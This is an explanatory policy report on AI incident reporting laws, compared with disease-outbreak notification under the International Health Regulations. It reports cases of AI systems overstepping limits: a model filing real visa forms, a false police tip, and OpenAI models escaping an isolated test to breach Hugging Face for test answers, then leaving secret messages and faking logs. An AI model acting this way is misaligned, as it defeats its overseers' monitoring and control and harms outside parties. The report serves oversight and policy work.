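# Mandatory reporting of AI incidents, and how to track incidents when reporting stops

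## What incident reports are for and what they can show

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. An incident report is an account of such an event that someone with knowledge of it sends to an outside body, usually a government agency. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have filed such reports for decades, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require similar reports from AI companies. A *reporting duty* is an obligation to tell an authority about certain events within a set time. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes mandatory reporting from voluntary reporting, which an agency or professional body invites and guides, and citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups send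 in what they have seen.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to a near miss or an incident. Suppose engineers believe that a test computer has no internet connection, but it does. That connection is a hazard. If an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer with little supervision) uses it to send a form to a real government office, and the office throws the form away, the event is a near miss. If the office acts on the form and someone loses a visa, it is an incident. Usage varies, though. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which an "AI hazard" is itself an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so the term covers most near misses.

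### What governments want from reports

The form example resembles a real case. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that, during a test, it had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted the form there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Within days of the disclosure, the White House's task force on advanced AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

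The simplest reason to require incident reports is early warning. Congressman Nathaniel Moran gave this reason for the AI Incident Reporting Act, which he introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the bill would give developers of the most capable models seven days to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce, which would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders. Reports meant for early warning can leave out detail as long as they arrive quickly.

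Learning from an incident takes an investigation, because engineers at other companies need to know which control failed and why. The benefit can be large, since developers build similar systems and make similar mistakes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without adequate safeguards, and its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after this became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, notes that reporting can also reveal harms that no regulator thought to list in advance, provided the law defines reportable events by their outcome. It also argues that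 reporting costs little compared with other forms of regulation, since a company bears the cost only when something has gone wrong.

Incident reports also support accountability, because they record what a company knew and when, and a regulator, court or plaintiff can use that record. This can conflict with learning from incidents, since a more candid report is more useful both to engineers trying to prevent the next failure and to lawyers trying to prove the last one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, from dams to pharmaceuticals, and concludes that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice. The prospect of a fine deters people from reporting voluntarily to an agency that can impose one. Wei and Heim suggest running a separate system for each goal.

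Nobody has settled which goal of AI incident reporting comes first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the report templates proposed by the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, and attributes many of their differences to a lack of agreement on what a report is for. A report might supply enough detail for a full causal analysis, or only flag an event for someone else to investigate. These purposes call for different forms, and probably different deadlines.

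### What only the developer can see

Regulated industries know more about their products than their regulators do. The California report cites tobacco as a warning. Manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and it took decades of litigation, ending in a 1998 settlement, to bring the evidence out. The gap is wider with AI because the record of what a model did usually sits in its developer's logs, and an outsider who sees the result may not know that an AI system produced it. For example, a visa officer who opens an incomplete application may not realize an AI system prepared it.

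Testing before release does not reveal every problem. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that developers keep finding unexpected behaviour after release, when private companies hold most of the information about how their systems perform. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that outsiders can neither analyse an incident nor hold anyone to account for it while those records stay inside the company. Existing laws have not changed this much. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, the public learned of the incidents of 2026 from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and the AI firms' own announcements. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach, probably the best known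 of these incidents, fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The tobacco comparison fits these cases imperfectly, because the AI companies often did not know about the incidents either. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company took 72 days to notice. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security firm, compares that delay with the 84 days between an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal and OpenAI's notice to Australia. Automated monitoring misses many incidents even in ordinary commercial use. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues of cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than monitoring software raised 38.3% of incidents. A duty to report known incidents does little unless companies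 must also look for them.

Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own machine, and the company that trained it has no logs of that use. This is Matias and Zhang's main objection to reporting rules that cover only the developers of the largest models.

### Whether harm must have occurred

Official definitions disagree on whether an incident requires harm, and this determines which events are reported. The OECD's definition requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also requires harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 and New York's later RAISE Act mostly require harm too, but they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this materially increases catastrophic risk. The voluntary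 guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 goes furthest. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits an operator has set, whether or not it causes harm. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces this definition.

Whether the visa applications count as an incident depends on how the term is defined. Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident, but they are hard to count as any kind of incident under the OECD's definition, because the department processed none of them and said that the model had not compromised its systems.

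### Reporting, sharing and responding

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI developers, separates three activities that need different rules. People often use "incident reporting" for anything a company does or says after a failure.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
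|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | At once, when someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all parties | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Oversight of safety and security | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

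For the false police tip, response would mean shutting down the test and finding out what else the model had sent. Reporting would mean formally notifying whichever authority the law names, and sharing would mean telling other developers what had gone wrong in the test set-up so they could check their own. Legislators can do damage by confusing the three. If a remark in a sharing forum triggers a legal duty to report, companies will say less there. Receiving reports also doesn't give an agency the staff to act on them.

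The Forum concludes that near misses generally belong in voluntary sharing, because a broad reporting requirement would bury the serious reports and discourage early warnings. GovAI, by contrast, recommends that reporting duties cover near misses. The Forum's worry about volume is fair, but its members are the companies that would have to file, which is a reason for some caution about its preference. The 2026 failures that alarmed governments were also largely near misses or breaches with little direct damage, and the public heard of many of them only because a company chose to disclose them. The choice depends heavily on how narrowly a law can define a near miss.

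### What a count of reports can show

Once reports come in, somebody will add them up, and a rising total will look like rising danger. It may be nothing of the kind. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, both borrow from epidemiology to make the same point: a raw count mixes three separate quantities. Written out, they multiply:

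**recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × reporting share**

*Exposure* is the amount of use over which incidents can occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The *reporting share* is the fraction of actual incidents that appear in the record. The equation is true by definition, as long as the record counts each incident once and uses one definition of an incident. It shows how many of the terms an analyst must know to interpret a count.

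Take a record that holds 50 reports in one year and 90 in the next, while use of the system doubles. Reports have grown by a factor of 1.8 and exposure by a factor of 2, so the product of the other two terms has changed by 1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9. If the reporting share stayed constant, the rate of incidents per use fell by 10%, even though the count rose by 80%. But nothing in the two totals reveals whether the share stayed constant. Suppose that it was 20% in the first year and that use went from one million to two million occasions. The first year then had 250 actual incidents, or 250 per million uses. The second year depends entirely on the share:

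| Reporting share in year two | Actual incidents | Per million uses | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 600 | 300 | up 20% |
| 20% | 450 | 225 | down 10% |
| 30% | 300 | 150 | down 40% |

The 90 reports are consistent with a system becoming more dangerous or one becoming much safer. A new law, a newspaper scandal or an easier online form could each change the share by this much.

The share of incidents that get reported varies widely between fields. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's records, whereas the California report cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. For AI, this share is seldom estimated, and data on exposure (how much a system is used) is often missing too. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues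 for treating exposure as part of the question from the start, since a crash count for automated cars cannot show their risk without the number of miles they drove.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which American users raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly press reports, rose from two to twelve, and someone who had only the database would have concluded that chatbots were getting worse. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. When Mengesha and colleagues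 allowed for errors of up to a factor of two, they found only a 59% probability that the number of these conversations rose while the rate of bad responses fell.

Self-driving cars allow a more direct check, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the monthly counts were almost uncorrelated (0.12). Some of that mismatch must be chance, because the database never listed more than four such incidents in a month. Still, the database would be a poor substitute if the mandatory reports stopped.

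Reporting duties can *lapse*, meaning that they end, are suspended or are narrowed, as when governments stopped requiring reports of COVID-19 cases. A lapse pushes the reporting share in the equation towards zero, so the count falls regardless of how many incidents occur. Analysts then have to rely on a *proxy indicator*, a measurement that moves with the number of incidents but is made for another purpose or by another party. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, built an index from incidents reported in the press, companies' own moderation reports and lawsuits, and found that use of AI is growing substantially faster than the index. That suggests a falling rate of incidents relative to use, but only if the share of incidents that reaches the index has held steady, and the study calls the index very noisy.

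Legislators have to design a duty to report incidents that leads to prompt and truthful reports, as states have already tried to do for disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations. Everyone who relies on those reports also has to know what to monitor when none arrive.

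## How states notify disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement under which 197 states must warn the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, of outbreaks and other health dangers that might cross a border. States rewrote the Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and the new version took effect in June 2007. WHO's member states amended the Regulations at the World Health Assembly in June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states, and on 19 September 2026 for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the waiting period for future amendments. Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. The amended articles are in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health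 emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

The Regulations cover more than infections. They define an "event" as any manifestation of disease or any occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so a chemical spill can count before it has made anyone ill.

### From a clinic to WHO

Governments have the duty to notify, and Annex 1 describes the chain of reporting that each must build within its country. Local health staff must be able to detect more disease or death than expected for that time and place, and to report immediately what they know, such as symptoms, laboratory results and the number of deaths. Provincial or other intermediate officials confirm the report and, if the event is urgent, notify the national government. An event is urgent if its impact is serious, or if it is unusual and likely to spread.

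The national government then has 48 hours to assess an urgent report. If it finds that the event may be an international emergency, Article 6 gives it 24 hours to notify WHO. It sends the notification through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that each state designates and that WHO must be able to reach at any hour. The officials who assess the danger may work in a different office, so the 2024 amendments added a National IHR Authority to coordinate the work across government. A state may give both roles to one body.

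After notifying WHO, the state must keep sending it what it learns and report any difficulties it faces and the support it needs. If officials have too little information to complete the assessment, under Article 8 they should still keep WHO advised and consult it, which the 2005 text only permitted.

A national government has 48 hours after receiving a report of an urgent event to assess it, and 24 hours after finishing the assessment to notify WHO. A government that meets both deadlines therefore notifies WHO within three days of hearing about the event. Local staff must report an event "immediately" once they notice it, but no deadline covers the time it takes them to notice. A state can meet every deadline and still notify WHO of an outbreak that began months earlier.

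### The Annex 2 test

Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a decision instrument, a short test that officials use to decide whether they must notify WHO of an event. States must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, without applying the test.

Officials must always apply the test to certain other diseases, because they are known to do serious harm and spread quickly between countries. These are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers (Ebola, Lassa and Marburg), and diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. Officials must also apply the test to any other event of potential international concern, even if its cause is unknown. The amendments added a specific mention here of clusters of severe acute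 respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, as marked in the version published by the Council of the European Union.

The test has four questions, each with sub-questions. A "yes" to any sub-question is enough for a "yes" to its main question.

| Main question | Sub-questions |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Is the number of cases or deaths large for the place, time or population? Could the impact be high? Does the state need outside help to detect, investigate or control the event? |
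| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Is it unusual, for instance because the cause is unknown? Is it unexpected, for instance because the country had eliminated the disease? |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Is there evidence of a link to similar events in other states? Does anything, such as a patient's recent travel, suggest that the disease could cross a border? |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Have similar events led to restrictions before? Is the suspected source an imported or exported product? Did the event occur at an international gathering or in an area of intense tourism? Have foreign officials or international media asked for information? |

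If officials answer "yes" to at least two of the four main questions, the state must notify WHO. Otherwise, the flow chart in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* directs them to wait to notify and to reassess when they have more information.

States deliberately set a low threshold for notification. An event can meet it without causing any deaths, since the potential for a high impact counts as serious. The fourth question also depends on how other people react. A call from a foreign journalist is enough for a "yes", so press coverage can help make a domestic event notifiable.

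### The test applied to an Ebola outbreak

An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how early the test can produce a result. On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a health zone in the eastern province of Ituri (WHO, 2026). Four health workers had died within four days.

The impact was serious because health staff were among the cases, which Annex 2 lists as an example of high impact. The event was also unusual because its cause was unknown. On the facts in the alert, these two "yes" answers made the event notifiable before any laboratory had identified a virus.

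The other two questions were harder to answer on 5 May but easy by the middle of the month. A response team investigated on 13 May, and on 15 May a laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo virus, a cause of Ebola disease for which no approved vaccine or treatment exists. On 15 and 16 May, two people who had travelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested positive in Kampala, the capital of Uganda, which showed that the disease had spread internationally. Governments had restricted travel in response to earlier Ebola outbreaks, so the answer to the fourth question was also "yes".

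WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri by 16 May. Confirmation had come ten days after the alert. Under the test, officials need not wait for a diagnosis, but the test does not shorten the time investigators take to reach a remote health zone.

### Reports from other sources

A government may not know about an outbreak, or may want to keep it secret. Article 9 therefore allows WHO to use reports from any source, including the press, doctors and charities. WHO must assess each report, tell the government concerned, and try to verify the report with it before acting. WHO may keep a source confidential only where it can justify doing so, which gives limited protection to a doctor who reports directly to WHO.

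Article 9 also requires a state that finds evidence of a health risk outside its territory, through an infected traveller or contaminated goods, to inform WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. The two patients in Kampala were such evidence. Even if a government conceals an outbreak, its neighbours' laboratories may therefore detect it and their governments report it.

In *verification*, a state tells WHO whether a reported event on its territory is real and what its status is. Article 10 obliges WHO to request verification whenever an unofficial report suggests a possible international emergency. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and must supply the information it already has. WHO must offer to help assess the danger. If the state refuses the offer and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. The 2024 amendments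 also replaced "may" with "should" in this provision.

WHO finds unofficial reports mostly by monitoring published material. The main tool that *Global public health intelligence* describes is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a system that collects online news, social media and official websites and uses language-processing software to help analysts screen them. Little of this material turns out to matter. According to *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea*, the country's disease control agency collected 99,945 items through the system over five months in 2023. Analysts kept 2,844 as possible signals and, after verification, identified 425 events that could threaten South Korea, about one for every 235 items.

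According to *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance*, rumours also rarely contain the detail that a response needs, and a false one can bring unwarranted sanctions on a country. Poor countries with weak surveillance are most at risk, because they have the most difficulty showing that a rumour is false.

### What WHO may pass on

Under Article 11, WHO may use the information a state gives it to verify and assess an event and to assist the state, but may not make that information generally available to other states unless the state agrees or one of several conditions holds. WHO may share it after declaring an international emergency or confirming that the disease has spread between countries. It may also share it if control measures are unlikely to work, if the state lacks the capacity to carry them out, or if the situation demands immediate international controls on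 travel or trade. WHO must consult the state first. It may release the information to the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

These limits protect notifications and consultations, but not what WHO learns from the press or other unofficial sources, which Article 9 directs it to make available to states. A government therefore keeps some control over the information if it notifies WHO before journalists report the outbreak. This is one of the few ways the Regulations reward a state for reporting first.

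### Declaring an emergency

Under Article 12, WHO's Director-General decides whether a notified event is a *public health emergency of international concern*, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General weighs the state's information, the Annex 2 test, the scientific evidence, the risks to health and traffic, and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The Director-General must also consult the state where the event is happening. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the decision goes through the committee's procedure, so the state can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it.

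Directors-General have declared fewer than a dozen emergencies since 2007, whereas WHO assessed 472 events in 2025 alone. The Director-General declared an emergency over the Ebola outbreak on 17 May 2026, twelve days after the alert. At a media briefing on 20 May, the Director-General (2026) said that no predecessor had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met on 19 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

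The Director-General also decided that the outbreak was not a *pandemic emergency*, a higher level of alert that the 2024 amendments created. This alert applies only to communicable diseases, and only when four conditions all hold. The disease must have spread widely across several states or be at high risk of doing so, and it must exceed the capacity of their health systems or threaten to. It must also cause or threaten substantial social or economic disruption, and it must require rapid international action across the whole of government. Member states rejected a proposal for an alert level below a full emergency. The amendments did not change the 24-hour deadlines, the four questions or the rule of two "yes" answers.

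### How well officials apply the test

Two studies checked whether people using Annex 2 reach consistent and correct answers. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, by Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2011), reports how 142 focal points, of 193 invited, judged ten fictitious events. They answered the four questions for each event and decided whether it was notifiable. Seven experts judged the same events, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them gave it.

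Median agreement among focal points was 78%. On six events, a clear majority (76% to 91%) wanted to notify. These events included drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic and a SARS-like pneumonia that killed health workers. On the other four, agreement was only 54% to 60%. Respondents disagreed about how serious a moderate rise in dengue was, and about whether the local appearance of bacteria that resist every antibiotic counted as unusual.

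The typical focal point agreed with the experts on four of the five notifiable events but on only two of the four that were not notifiable. About 64% of focal points broke the rule of two "yes" answers at least once, which the experts never did, and the breaches affected 15% of all the focal points' assessments. Most respondents had little practice with Annex 2. In the previous year, 18% had not used it and another 51% had used it less than once a month.

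These answers were anonymous and had no consequences. They show what officials think a state should notify, and respondents may have favoured notifying because it seemed more proper.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, studied 175 real past events instead, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or of drug resistance. An investigator applied the test to each event using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The test had flagged 44 of those 46, but also 80 of the other 129, so only about a third of the events it flagged were of international concern.

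The investigator's forecasts matched the experts' view of what happened for 96% of events on travel and trade restrictions, 81% on international spread, and only half on seriousness. Edelstein and colleagues suggest tightening the questions about seriousness and unusualness if WHO ever receives too many notifications. They do not think it does now, and they consider the false alarms acceptable because so little is missed.

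In both studies, officials who follow the test report too much, which suggests that its wording is not the main cause when governments fail to notify. Yet a WHO audit found that focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Haustein and colleagues, writing after the audit, blame weak surveillance, poor communication inside governments, and politics.

### Who tells WHO first

WHO has operated a system for detecting and verifying outbreaks since 1997 (WHO, 2022), so it had a decade of experience with unofficial sources before the current Regulations took effect. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* noted that unofficial reports had prompted most of WHO's recent outbreak investigations.

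Later figures are more favourable to governments, at least in some regions. A WHO report on three regions (2017) found that focal points were the first source for most events in the Americas and Europe in 2016, but in Africa the regional office detected events through its own routine monitoring.

The most detailed series comes from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Its reports to member states (PAHO, 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024) give the first source of information on each event and the number of verification requests that followed media reports or similar monitoring.

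| Report | Events | First learned from national authorities | Of these, through the focal point | Verification requests | Requests that states answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAHO, 2020 | 74 | 44 (59%) | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| PAHO, 2021 | 73 | 51 (70%) | 31 | 12 | 8 |
| PAHO, 2023 | 122 | 83 (68%) | 48 | 32 | 26 |
| PAHO, 2024 | 118 | 94 (80%) | 75 | 22 | 19 |

Focal points were the first source for 39% of events in the 2020 report and 64% in the 2024 report. This suggests that reporting improved, though the share would also rise if PAHO's staff had become worse at finding events themselves. The table also omits outbreaks that neither a government nor a journalist noticed.

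Even in 2024, WHO first learned of one event in five from a source other than a national authority. These events probably include many that governments were slowest to report, so they matter more than their number suggests.

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* measured the days between the estimated start of an outbreak and the first public report, for outbreaks from 1996 onwards. Outbreaks that nongovernmental sources reported first became public about ten days sooner after they started, on average, than those that governments reported first. The difference was not statistically significant, which the study attributes to the small number of outbreaks. Governments became significantly faster at reporting over the period.

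States often miss the deadline for answering WHO's verification requests. In 2016 they answered fewer than half on time in the three regions that WHO (2017) covers. In 2025 they answered 61% of 255 requests worldwide within 24 hours, according to WHO's report to its members, cited in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Ramakrishnan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, complains that nobody explained what happened to the other 100 or so. In its 2021 report, PAHO lists eight events for which verification took between 0 and 28 days, with a median of a day and a half. Four other requests, which PAHO first sent between late October 2020 and mid-January 2021, were still unanswered when it wrote the report.

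In the COVID-19 outbreak, WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. WHO asked the government for information on 1 January 2020, received it on 3 January, and alerted other states through its secure website on 5 January. The Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January.

Two reviews in 2021 disagreed about where the main fault lay. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the Regulations hold back rapid action and that the Wuhan outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020. A committee that reviewed the Regulations thought them largely sound and put more weight on states' failure to comply, above all with their duty to prepare. The two findings are compatible, because a deadline that runs only from a state's assessment is slow for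 a virus that spreads quickly, and slower still where the state lacks the surveillance to make that assessment. The new wording in Annex 2 on respiratory clusters would fit the Wuhan outbreak exactly, but the old text already covered events of unknown cause.

### Why governments hold back

Within days of a government reporting an outbreak, tourists may cancel trips and other countries may stop flights or refuse its exports. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, many governments banned travellers from southern Africa almost at once. A government that stays silent avoids these losses if the outbreak dies out, and may delay them for weeks if it does not.

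The Regulations contain no fines or sanctions that might change this calculation. Under Article 56, states first try to settle disputes by negotiation, then can refer them to the Director-General if both sides agree. Arbitration binds only states that have accepted it. The United States and the European Union wanted the 2024 amendments to include a stronger compliance body. Article 54 bis instead created a committee of all the states to help with implementation, and describes it as "non-adversarial, non-punitive".

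States that notify get some benefits in return. Confidentiality under Article 11 gives them time, and WHO must offer to help assess the outbreak and, if they accept, to help control it. The 2024 amendments also require WHO to improve access to vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency, and they created a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer countries.

The money available is modest. Ramakrishnan reports that WHO's contingency fund released 29.4 million dollars for 24 emergencies in 2025 and held 19.5 million at the end of the year. That is an average of just over 1.2 million dollars per emergency, far less than the cost of a lost tourist season.

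WHO also tries to protect states that report outbreaks openly by advising other states not to overreact. Its statement on the Ebola outbreak thanked the governments of the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" and urged every country to keep its borders open to travel and trade. Neither that advice nor the temporary recommendations that the Director-General issues during an emergency are binding, and Article 43 allows states to take stricter measures. A country harmed by those measures can ask for consultations, which the Director-General may help arrange, but it cannot claim compensation through the Regulations.

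## Which AI incidents must be reported

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of an outbreak that might spread, even if nobody has died. Most AI laws require a report only after harm has occurred. The *trigger* is the condition under which a company must report an event. It limits the reporting share, because an authority learns of events outside the trigger only if a company volunteers them or somebody else finds out.

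Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

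### The triggers in EU law

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
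- serious harm to property or the environment.

The outcome must already have happened. Fundamental rights are a partial exception, since a company can break the obligations that protect them without injuring anyone, as when a recruitment system rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin. The word "indirectly" widens the definition to include, for example, harm to a patient whose doctor chose the wrong treatment after relying on software that misread a scan.

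Two reporting duties use this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as models "with systemic risk". It requires them to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

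Companies can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). As summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and must report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Code's deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not name and which can count even if nobody is hurt. These include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, out of the company. Anyone who has the weights can run the model.

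### The four categories in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report *critical safety incidents*, which they define by the same four categories. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use matching wording for the definition.

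| Category | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized alteration or copying of them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Yes |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it does not count in a test designed to elicit it |

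A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Under New York's law, a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars, and the same is true of SB 53 according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

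Under these definitions, a developer would not have to report the theft of the weights of the world's most capable model until the theft caused death or bodily injury. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators added that condition to the categories on weights and loss of control in the final amendments.

New York moved in the same direction. Under the original RAISE bill, a "safety incident" needed only to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One example was a frontier model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. The final version replaced this definition with the four categories.

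The states differ on how much a developer must know before the duty to report begins. In California the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether a model's behaviour was deceptive can argue that it has not discovered one. In New York and Illinois the period starts once the developer knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred.

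### The Hugging Face breach under California's law

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well they could hack, with the usual safety filters off, in an isolated environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without being instructed to.

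Only California's law, of the three state laws, was in force. Nobody died or was injured, and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against each element of that category.

To meet the definition, the models must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They had bypassed its restrictions, but Arnold and Llerena noted in July that no public account showed whether the models had tried to hide this. The models may simply have used every means available to solve the task. In late August, a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, provided evidence of concealment. According to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, the agents had left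 secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like a clear case of deceiving whoever monitors it.

The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. The breach happened during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, so it arguably meets this element, as Arnold and Llerena also think. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead says the exclusion rules out the breach, because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation at the time.

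The hardest requirement to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far from such an event. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and the law gives no baseline for deciding when the increase is material.

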